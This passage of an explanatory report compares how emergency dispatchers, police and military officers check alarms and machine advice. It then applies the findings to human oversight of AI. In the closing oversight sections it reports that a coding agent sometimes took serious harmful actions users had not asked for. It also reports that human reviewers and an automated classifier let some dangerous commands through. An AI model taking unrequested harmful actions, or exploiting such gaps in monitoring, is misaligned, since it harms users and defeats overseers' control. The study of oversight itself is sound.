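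The improvement in decisions is statistically fragile. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs with random draws from a statistical model, and they admit that different draws could make the result non-significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but analysed 1,245, because they stopped the trial in time for a doctoral thesis and some patients withdrew.

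Dispatchers also appear to have repeated the randomisation when they didn't get advice. Before exclusions, the group with advice had 969 situations and the group without had 876, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, but dispatchers may have tried again mainly when they found a choice difficult, and nobody can tell how much that affected the comparison. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's overall risk of bias as high, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial. The Swedish result is encouraging but needs repeating.

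### Did they follow the right advice?

Dispatchers chose the patient the program recommended 54.0% of the time without seeing its advice and 80.9% of the time when they saw it. The advice therefore contradicted the choice they would have made in about 46% of situations, and they followed it in nearly six out of ten of these.

If dispatchers had given way to the program every time they disagreed with it, the share of correct decisions would have risen by 9.7 percentage points. Giving way in a random six out of ten disagreements would have produced an expected gain of about 5.7 points, and the actual gain was 5.8. So there is no sign that dispatchers could tell the program's good advice from its bad advice, though the trial was too small to rule out some skill at this. Their response to the colours that showed the program's confidence also suggests that they couldn't. The program was right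 in 78.5% of situations when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, at 81.7% and 80.3%. Bartlett and McCarley's participants similarly ignored their aid's strength ratings.

Spangler and colleagues estimate that 71.8% of decisions would be correct if dispatchers followed the program when it was confident and made their own choice otherwise. This rule might work nearly as well as always following the program, and it would give dispatchers practice at deciding for themselves.

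### Why some advice changes decisions

The Copenhagen alert's low PPV partly explains its small effect. More than four in five alerts were false, and the cry-wolf effect would lead dispatchers to take less notice of them. But dispatchers had also heard the caller, so how often the alert was right when it differed from their own judgement matters more than its overall PPV.

When an alert contradicted the dispatcher, it was right far less often than the PPV, which is the share of all alerts that were right. In the trial's analysis, the program flagged 54 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise. Based on the published rates, dispatchers wrongly suspected about 680 arrests, so at least 3,600 of the program's 4,283 false alerts concerned calls that they had correctly judged not to be arrests. An alert that contradicted the dispatcher was thus right about once in 70 times, or somewhat more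 often if some of the excluded arrests also count. In Sweden, the program was right considerably more often than the dispatcher when the two disagreed. Dispatchers probably responded differently to the two kinds of advice.

The Copenhagen dispatchers would not have learned from experience to heed the alert either. Among the cardiac arrests analysed, it appeared for only 22 that they then missed, or about one every three weeks across the whole centre. The system also gave more than four false alerts a day.

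Blomberg and colleagues call for a more specific program, one that gives fewer false alerts. A stricter threshold would achieve this, but it would probably also remove many useful alerts, because the cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss are likely to be those where the caller's words give weak evidence. A program that used different evidence, such as the sound of agonal breathing behind the caller's voice, might help more.

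Late alerts are a weaker explanation. The Copenhagen alert usually appeared before dispatchers had recognised the arrest, but it barely sped up recognition. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared in calls where it was hidden. They may already have been close to recognising the arrest, or may have finished their questions before acting on the alert. The Swedish dispatchers received advice when they asked for it, just as they had to choose.

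Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not complying, and think that more training and more confidence in the program might have helped. This is plausible, but neither trial measured trust. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew exactly how reliable their aid was and still underused it, so knowing an aid's reliability may not be enough to make people use it fully. In Sweden, compliance did not clearly change over nearly four years, and dispatchers who repeated the randomisation presumably wanted the advice.

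The best explanation for why the Copenhagen trial found no significant benefit is that dispatchers had little room to improve. They still overlooked some of the cardiac arrests the machine flagged, which is better explained by the low chance that an alert contradicting them was right. Distrust may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the trial's results.

Accurate advice can also fail because it isn't tied to a particular decision. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a Dutch emergency department, where doctors received a computer's estimate of each patient's risk. Given one patient who later did badly and one who didn't, the computer would rank them correctly about 84% of the time. The same measure for the Swedish program ranged from 58% to 75%, depending on the outcome, although the two trials had different patients. Yet the Dutch estimates changed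 the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Doctors may already have known which patients were at risk, and the estimates didn't include a suggestion about what to do, whereas the Swedish program marked the patient who should get the ambulance.

### Programs tested only on past or invented calls

Lee and colleagues searched for research on artificial intelligence in ambulance dispatch published between January 2021 and 8 August 2026. Of the 18 studies they included, only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised, and they conclude that these trials showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. They excluded conference papers and preprints, so they could have missed a very recent trial.

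In 11 of the other studies, researchers built a program from past records and tested it on similar records. None of them tested it on independent data, such as calls from another centre, or checked its calibration, meaning whether about 30% of patients given a 30% risk turn out to be ill. A program's estimates need to be well calibrated if a dispatcher wants to combine them with her own.

These studies found mixed results when they compared programs with dispatchers. *Machine Learning–Based Text Analysis to Predict Severely Injured Patients* compared a program with six dispatchers on road-accident calls in Taipei. Lee and colleagues report that the program was right 75.0% of the time and the dispatchers 76.8%. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a program gave 60.8% of patients the right priority, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The program over-triaged fewer patients (31.1%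 against 45.7%) but under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). It therefore avoided about ten cases of over-triage for each extra case of under-triage, which is an improvement only if a case of under-triage is less than about ten times as bad as a case of over-triage.

There is even less evidence for newer programs based on large language models. In a study by Shekhar and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini, a small model much less capable than current ones, chose which of several ambulance requests had the highest priority. Its choice matched the paramedics' in 76.5% of the scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. A dispatcher would most want advice on the scenarios where the paramedics disagreed, but comparing the program's choices with theirs can't show whether it was right in those cases.

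## What changes when a check is required before dispatch?

The dispatchers in Copenhagen and Sweden were free to ignore the program's advice. Some services instead require a check for certain calls and normally send a crew only afterwards. This rule removes the choice of whether to check, which people often make badly. Volunteers in experiments, for example, checked many alarms that weren't worth checking. But the rule also delays help when one of those calls is a real emergency.

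### Nurses in Washington's 911 centre

By about 2015, Washington, DC, sometimes had no ambulance free when someone rang 911. The city received about 1.8 calls per resident per year, compared with 0.7 nationally, according to a podcast interview with Kevin Wilson, a data scientist who helped run the trial described here (Probable Causation, *Episode 83*, 2022). In April 2018 the city put nurses in the 911 centre to deal with callers who probably didn't need an ambulance. *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effects of Nurse-led Triage of 911 Calls* (Wilson, Johnson and Hatzimasoura, 2024) tested the change over the first year.

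The call-taker first went through the usual script, which ends in a code for the caller's problem. Fifty codes qualified for the trial, including sprained ankles and general pain. The caller also had to be an adult calling on their own behalf, and a nurse had to be free. For each eligible call, the computer randomly enabled or greyed out a button that transferred the caller to a nurse. The trial's registry entry, The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line*, lists 6,053 participants.

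The nurse asked more questions and then sent an ambulance, arranged a ride to a clinic or urgent care centre, or advised the caller to rest at home. Callers could insist on an ambulance at any point. McCourt School of Public Policy's *How nurse-led triage is better connecting DC's 911 callers to appropriate care* gives the main results:

| | Usual response | Nurse available |
|---|---|---|
| The city sent an ambulance | 97% | 56% |
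| An ambulance took the caller to hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit within 24 hours (Medicaid only) | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours (Medicaid only) | 2.5% | 8.2% |

The last two rows cover only the half of callers who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because the researchers had no claims records for the rest.

The table understates the nurses' effect on the calls they handled. Call-takers could still send a crew themselves, and according to Wilson they did so in about 40% of calls where they could have used the button. So of every 100 callers in the nurse group, about 60 reached a nurse, and only about 16 of those 60 got an ambulance. Early on, the nurses sent ambulances too readily, and the city retrained them. Most of the nurses came from telephone advice lines, where telling a worried caller to ring 911 doesn't use any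 of the employer's ambulances.

Wilson reported "no obvious negative health outcomes that we could detect", but the trial could have detected only fairly common harm. If about 3,000 callers were in the nurse group and the change seriously harmed none of them, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, one caller would be seriously harmed for every 410 ambulances saved. For outcomes that appear only in Medicaid claims, the group is half as large, so the risk could be twice as high.

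The claims data also look incomplete. Ambulances took 73% of the usual-response group to hospital, yet only 29.5% of the Medicaid callers in that group had a recorded emergency visit within a day. Medicaid callers may have differed from the rest, or the researchers may have counted only some kinds of visit, but the researchers probably also failed to match some callers to their claims. They often had only a telephone number and a name a call-taker had typed in a hurry. Ambulance crews recorded insurance details, so people who went by ambulance were easier to trace. That could have distorted the comparison, because fewer people in the nurse group went by ambulance.

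One of the city's main aims was to get ambulances to patients with heart attacks sooner, but the trial couldn't show whether this happened. Eligible calls were only about 4% of the city's medical calls, too few to have much effect on the rest. One conversation with a nurse didn't change people's habits either. Six months later, about 43% of the Medicaid callers in each group had been to an emergency department.

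Wilson estimated that the programme saved about $1.5 million in ambulance rides and cost about $1 million. But a city can't buy part of an ambulance, and each one costs at least $1 million a year to run, so the saving is real only if the city can run one fewer ambulance or use it for someone else. Other places may have less reason to try such a programme. In *Can 911 triage nurses improve care and save money*, Kelly reports the argument that most ambulance services are paid by the ride and would lose income.

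Under this design, a caller got the usual response if no nurse was free. A shortage of nurses therefore reduced the savings but did not leave callers waiting for a check.

### Four more minutes in England, at most

Ambulance services in England used to have 60 seconds to assess most calls before the clock started on their response-time targets. They had to reach nearly half of all callers within eight minutes, so dispatchers often sent a vehicle before anyone knew what was wrong, or sent several and cancelled the spares. *Cross-sectional study of the prehospital management of adult patients* shows this in 132 suspected seizures, for which the services sent 194 vehicles. The typical (median) ambulance set off 41 seconds into the call, and the call handler made a preliminary diagnosis at 125 seconds.

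In 2015 the Ambulance Response Programme began giving call handlers more time, at first up to 180 seconds in total and later up to 240. The most urgent calls were exempt. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, compared services that made the change with others that had not yet done so, before and after it began. This is weaker than a randomised trial, because the two groups of services may have differed in other ways, but it does allow for rising demand and bad winters. The table gives the changes in four services that started in October 2015, relative to four that waited:

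| | Most urgent calls | Other eight-minute calls | Lower-priority calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles assigned, per 100 incidents | 10 fewer | 6 fewer | 12 fewer |
| Vehicles that arrived, per 100 incidents | 6 fewer | No change | 2 fewer |
| Median time from call to arrival | No change | No change | 149 seconds longer |
| Time within which 95% of patients had a vehicle | 9 seconds shorter each week | 167 seconds shorter, then 8 more each week | No change |

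Most of the saving came from vehicles that would have set off and then turned back. Turner and colleagues estimate that the change could free 10,243 vehicles a week across England. Many of those vehicles would have lost only a few minutes, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. But vehicles that aren't sent to the wrong patient are available for those who need them, which probably explains why the longest waits among serious calls became shorter.

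The share of the second group reached within eight minutes also rose by 6.6 percentage points. This figure is harder to interpret because the clock could now start up to two minutes later. Turner and colleagues argue that the later start gave no advantage, since staff also waited longer before assigning a vehicle. Still, patients' median wait from the call to a vehicle's arrival did not change. A few staff told the researchers that the reform was just a new way to manipulate the figures. The improvement in the longest waits does not depend on when the clock starts, so it is better evidence that the reform worked.

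Turner and colleagues also looked for the point at which further questions stop being useful. In London and Yorkshire, call handlers had finished assessing more than 90% of serious calls by 240 seconds. The South Western service tried 300 seconds, and some of its response times got worse. NHS England (2017) then recommended a limit of 240 seconds for every service. When the time runs out, the dispatcher sends a vehicle without a final assessment. In the South West, which used different triage software, call handlers had not finished assessing 28% of the second group by 240 seconds.

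A longer check is safe only if patients who can't wait skip it. Call handlers therefore began with three questions about consciousness and breathing, and sent help at once if the patient was not breathing, or was unconscious and breathing noisily. In four services, these questions and a few other answers, such as choking, picked out 2.4% of calls for an immediate response. These calls included 68% of all cardiac arrests, though the share ranged from 40% to 79% between services. Only 16% of the calls picked out were cardiac arrests.

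The South Central service found that three-quarters of the most urgent calls missed by its opening questions fell under four descriptions, such as seizures and breathing problems, so it began sending help at once for those too. This sped up the response to the most urgent calls but gave up part of the saving. London added the three questions in January 2017, and the average time to identify a possible cardiac arrest fell from 65 seconds to 35. Turner and colleagues calculate that the same gain everywhere might save 272 lives a year, but only if ambulances also arrive 30 seconds sooner, which nobody had yet shown.

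The services reported no serious incident that they attributed to the extra assessment time. But they were judging themselves, using incident reports and call audits, and a death made slightly more likely by a two-minute delay would not look like an incident. General research on response times is more reassuring. Turner and colleagues cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in deaths when the response took longer than eight minutes. Cardiac arrest is the clear exception and the main reason for the opening questions.

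### Burglar alarms and who pays for the false ones

Nearly all the burglar alarms that police respond to are false, and the cheapest check is a telephone call. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the monitoring company rings the building and calls the police if nobody answers or the person who answers doesn't know the code.

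Calling the house before dispatch works well when a resident has set off the alarm by mistake. In an empty house nobody answers, whether the cause is a burglar or a faulty sensor, so the call provides almost no information and the police go anyway. The Town of Atherton's *False Alarm Responses* (2018) reports that dispatchers in this small Californian town cancelled more than half of about 2,160 alarms in 2017 after confirming that they were false. Officers attended the other thousand or so, and all of those were false too.

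Salt Lake City adopted a stricter rule in December 2000. Police would respond to a burglar alarm only after someone, usually a private guard, had seen signs of a crime. Panic buttons and other alarms that a person sets off deliberately still bring the police at once. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), officers had been taking up to 40 minutes on average to reach alarms and had grown complacent about them. Blackstone and colleagues report that private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15 minutes. A guard's check can therefore make the whole response faster, if the police then come quickly to a confirmed burglary.

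Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*. But the number of valid alarms officers attended fell by about the same proportion, from 64 to 5, and 99% of the remaining responses were to false alarms. If guards had confirmed those alarms first, far more of them should have been real. Most of the 898 were probably panic and robbery alarms, which need no confirmation, and the police probably recorded a guard's report of a break-in as a burglary in progress rather than as an alarm.

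If that explanation is wrong, the police were missing about 59 real events a year that they used to attend, while making about 8,500 fewer trips. The department valued the officers' time it saved at $508,920, or about $8,600 per missed event. Since officers had been arriving after 40 minutes, usually too late to catch anyone, the change might be worthwhile even if they did miss those events.

The effect on burglary is uncertain. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of similar cities without the rule, and found 26% fewer burglaries than the comparison predicted. However, they had detailed enough records for only one city with the rule, and had to estimate several missing years of data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, an opinion column in the security trade press, objects that property crimes in the city rose slightly between 2000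 and 2005 while they fell nationally. This is weak evidence against the rule, because it covers all property crime and has no proper comparison group. It is safer to conclude that burglaries did not surge once the police stopped answering unconfirmed alarms.

Other cities had very different results from rules with the same name. Blackstone and colleagues give the change in false alarms reported to police:

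| City | False alarms in the year before | Change after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | −92% |
| Burien | 1,041 | −89% |
| Dallas | 57,307 | −45% (one year) |
| Breckenridge | 738 | −24% |
| Lakewood | 7,111 | −16% |
| Aurora | 14,311 | −8% |
| Broomfield | 2,508 | −7% |

In Aurora, 92% of false alarms remained, which is very unlikely under a rule that truly required an eyewitness. Exceptions or loose enforcement seem the most likely reasons. A manager who wants to copy Salt Lake City should therefore find out exactly what counts as confirmation there.

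In 2012, British police chiefs accepted a less demanding form of confirmation, a second activation that indicates movement inside the building. Requiring two sensors to activate rules out a false alarm caused by a fault in one of them, but not one caused by something that triggers both. For example, a dog that walks through two rooms can set off a sensor in each. Blackstone and colleagues cite a British study in which pets had triggered 10% of alarms.

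The eyewitness rule also changes who pays. When police answer every alarm, taxpayers bear most of the cost, although most of them have no alarm, and owners have little reason to repair a bad sensor. Under Salt Lake City's rule, the owner pays for the guard. The police department estimated that this would add no more than about $5 a month for most people, compared with fines of $100 for a false alarm under the old system. Owners who can't afford a guard can ask a neighbour to look or go themselves. This is cheaper, but an unarmed person could meet a burglar.

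Blackstone and colleagues suggest that similar solutions could work for fire and ambulance calls. Charging for mistakes is much harder to justify for those calls. An owner can fix a sensor, but a man with chest pain can't tell whether he is having a heart attack, and a fee might deter him from calling. Washington's nurses avoid this problem because the city pays for the check.

### Gunshot sensors

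Some American cities pay for microphones to detect gunfire. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, from a company now called SoundThinking. Software locates a bang by comparing when the sound reached several microphones, and classifies it as a gunshot or not. One of the company's reviewers then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform, and usually decides within about a minute whether to alert the police.

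This check is fast but not independent, because the reviewer listens to the same recording that the software analyzed. A reviewer can reject a helicopter or a slammed door that the software mistook for gunfire, but both may misclassify a firework that sounds just like a gun on those microphones.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General reported in August 2021 on 50,176 alerts that had passed this review over the previous year and a half. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The company replied that someone may have fired a gun even when there is no physical evidence, and that an audit had found its system 97% accurate.

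The reply is partly right, since someone can fire into the air and drive off before the police arrive. But the company commissioned the audit, which relied on police to report errors, and officers who find an empty street don't usually know whether the alert was wrong. The true share of alerts caused by gunfire must lie between the two figures. The lower figure may matter more for dispatch, because an accurate alert can still send officers to a corner where there is nobody to help or arrest.

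Sending police to alerts may also delay help for people who call 911. Chicago's police districts adopted the sensors at different times, which let the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimate the effect. They found that after a district adopted the sensors, police set off for 911 calls about a minute later and arrived nearly two minutes later. They attribute this to officers being busy with alerts, which the department required them to answer quickly. Other changes in the districts could have contributed, because the sensors weren't assigned at random. If the economists are right, 911 callers waited longer because a one-minute review let most alerts through and left patrol officers to do the real checking. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

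### Warnings of a missile attack

An ambulance or a patrol car can turn round if later information shows that nobody needs it, but a nuclear missile can't. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet attack on the United States got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. NORAD's computers showed the attack as real, and the same picture appeared at other command posts, including the Pentagon's. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch.

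On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more seconds later. Its staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed a new attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed nothing. Another false warning came three days later, and engineers traced both to a failed chip in a communications computer. The chip had been putting false numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

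In 1979, the agreement between command posts confirmed almost nothing, because they all took their data from the same source. Checking with the sensor stations was useful because the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so it couldn't affect what the stations reported. That check would not have helped if the sensors had been faulty. But NORAD could check several kinds of sensor, and a single cause is unlikely to produce false readings from both a satellite that detects the heat of a launch and a radar that tracks objects in flight.

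The check also had to be quick, since a missile from a submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. Crews used that time to start the bombers' engines, a step they could undo. A dispatcher makes the same kind of partial response by sending an ambulance while still asking questions.

If the sensors had given no clear answer, the right fallback would have been to wait, because a launch in response to a false alarm could start the war that the system exists to detect. England does the opposite with ambulances, sending one when the call handler runs out of time, because a wasted trip does little harm and the crew can turn back.

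## How far do these findings apply to human oversight of AI systems?

The officers who checked the false missile warnings had to decide whether a machine was right before anyone acted on its output. Many people now make less dramatic decisions of this kind at work. A doctor reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient, or a programmer decides whether a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software largely by itself, may carry out its next command. Both are exercising human oversight, which is a person's duty and power to monitor an automated decision system and to correct or stop it.

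We can apply the findings about alarms by treating each AI output or proposed action as an event, and the faulty ones as real events. The overseer can approve an output, check it or stop it, much as a dispatcher can do nothing, check the alarm or send a crew.

| | The output is faulty | The output is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops or corrects it | Hit | False alarm |
| The overseer approves it | Miss | Correct rejection |

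An alarm draws attention to a possible problem, but an AI output usually looks finished. Approving it is therefore more like assuming all is well because no alarm has sounded than like responding to an alarm. In the simulated chemical plant, students almost never checked green lights that were right 98% of the time. If people treat AI outputs the same way, they will stop checking a system that is still wrong 2% of the time.

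### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer may miss a fault because her d′ is low or because her threshold for objecting is too high. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that takes the same approach, describes the overseer as searching for cues that a system is behaving badly. She may miss those cues because of poor attention, weak motivation or too little training.

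The distinction between d′ and threshold matters when an organisation chooses a remedy. If a bank's reviewers approve many wrong loan decisions, training that shows them examples of wrong decisions should raise their d′. Only warning them about AI mistakes is more likely to loosen their threshold, so that they stop more right decisions as well as more wrong ones.

Incentives also act mainly on the threshold. If the bank counts how many cases each reviewer clears in an hour, every objection slows her down, so she will want stronger evidence before objecting. A bonus for each fault she finds would have the opposite effect. Pay can raise d′ only if it makes her look more carefully and the screen shows evidence of faults for her to find.

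A screen that shows only the system's recommendation and a confidence score gives a person reviewing an application no independent evidence. An operator who checks an alarm by rereading the same sensor has the same problem. Showing the applicant's documents beside the recommendation would help if the reviewer can interpret them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are usually either experts in the subject or specialists trained to detect AI failures. These two groups will probably notice different faults. For example, a doctor may spot a wrong dose, while a specialist in AI failures may recognise an invented reference.

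These predictions come from the theory, and the evidence for them is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits.

### Catching planted errors

The most direct way to test oversight is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical information service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly.

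Rarity probably doesn't explain these misses, because 22% of the drafts were faulty. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and edited roughly another 30% without fixing the error, so an edit is weak evidence that someone has checked the content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and false statements. This was a small simulation, and doctors might take more care over their own patients, although 75% of those in the study considered the drafts safe.

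In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code with a defect that visibly failed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

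A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the hypothesis from the study of drivers that people watch automation closely after it fails and relax when it works again.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when the stakes were low or after the system had done well for a while. This is the right choice under the cost model, as long as the system's past success is a good guide to its next output. Others didn't notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

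By far the largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's coding agent would, by default, stop asking users to approve each command and let an automatic classifier make most of these decisions. To support the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through the session, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these commands, testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

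| Reviewers | Faulty outputs | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors editing replies | 4 of 18 drafts | About 25–35% |
| 36 people using a coding agent | Silent defects straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| The same people | Silent defects after a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 |
| 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired, or learned that prompts were nearly always harmless. Part of the decline could also arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers who see a late one. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

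The 13.6% figure may understate what people would catch in their own work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't separate a low d′ from a strict threshold for refusing. If they refused 3%, the overall refusal rate among real users, their d′ was about 0.8. To catch 90% of dangerous commands with that d′, they would have to refuse about 69% of harmless ones. But this calculation assumes the testers weighed the evidence in each prompt, and many of them probably never read it.

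The testers would also have added little protection as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, though he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe.

Adding more reviewers helps only if the organisation combines their judgements sensibly. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when the targets were rare. Pooling their judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses at the lowest base rate, where individuals missed more than half of the targets. When individuals miss that many, a majority vote can miss even more. If five people independently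 catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 13.6%, a majority will refuse only about 2% of them. If one objection is enough to stop a command, the group will stop about 52% of the dangerous commands, but also many more harmless ones.

### Approval rates in real use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate alone can't support that conclusion. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 proposed commands are faulty, and two users each approve 97%. One reads carefully and refuses all 10, along with 20 sound commands she doesn't want. The other refuses 30 commands at random, and will usually stop none of the faulty ones. If fewer than 3% of commands are faulty, users are refusing more often than an overseer who refused only the faulty ones would.

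Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. The gap between 3% and 39% may therefore reflect how often people have something to object to, as well as how closely they look.

Quick approval isn't necessarily a mistake, either. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read, a user would spend an average of more than four hours reading for every dangerous command she came across. Even if she always recognised the dangerous ones, reading everything would be worthwhile only if the damage she prevented each time was worth more than about four hours of her time. That would be true of a command that wiped a company's main database, but not of one that deleted a temporary file.

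Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people gain experience with the same coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But people also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%.

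Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, and a good reason not to equate automatic approval with neglect. But an interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. In 32% of interruptions, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. An AI model assigned these reasons, so the percentages are approximate. There may also have been differences from the start between people who reach 750 sessions and those who give up sooner.

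An intervention rate can be misleading on its own. According to the company's internal figures, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have had fewer mistakes to correct, which someone who saw only the drop in interventions could mistake for carelessness.

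Human involvement is also lower on complex work. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Approving fewer steps is a reasonable way to save time, but errors in complex tasks are probably harder to spot.

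Comparing outcomes would be more informative than counting approvals, and Anthropic tried to do this using sessions its safety system had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. This is only weak evidence that manual approval works less well, because users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

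### How much of the outcome does the overseer determine?

An overseer can have full authority to stop a system and still have little influence over what happens. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of causal responsibility, meaning how much the overseer actually contributes to the outcome, and distinguishes it from role responsibility, the duties for which the overseer is accountable.

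Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. It divides the uncertainty that remains in the outcome once we know the machine's output by the outcome's total uncertainty:

H(outcome | machine's output) / H(outcome)

The result is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the output tells us nothing about the outcome.

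Suppose a system advises "approve" and "stop" equally often, and the overseer follows each kind of advice 95% of the time. The two outcomes are then equally common, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once we know the advice, the only uncertainty left is whether she departs from it:

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore 0.29 divided by 1, or about 0.29. It is larger than 5% because entropy rises steeply when an outcome stops being certain.

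| Share of advice she follows | Her responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to autonomous weapons and find that human responsibility is often low even when people carry out major functions. They conclude that broad policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading. This warning is useful because an organisation can easily assume that a person who is present has influence. But the measure does not show whether the influence is good. An overseer who overrules a random 5% of the advice gets the same score, 0.29, as one who overrules only the 5% that is wrong, while an overseer who studies every case and finds that the machine is always right gets 0.

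The ratio can also be high when a person rarely changes the outcome. Suppose we record every command a coding agent proposes as the same output, "go ahead". The user then accounts for all the uncertainty in the outcome, so her responsibility is 1 even if she refuses only 3% of commands and the total uncertainty is just 0.19 bits. Douer and Meyer also assume that conditions stay the same and that we know how both the person and the machine behave, which is rarely true of a new AI system.

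The measure is most useful for deciding whether it is fair to blame the overseer. Douer and Meyer use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. In its guidance, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warns organisations not to use human oversight to shift responsibility for system failures.

### What European law requires

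The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and systems that classify emergency calls or prioritize ambulance dispatch. Programs like those in the Copenhagen and Swedish trials would therefore probably count as high-risk, but ordinary coding agents generally would not.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

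- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

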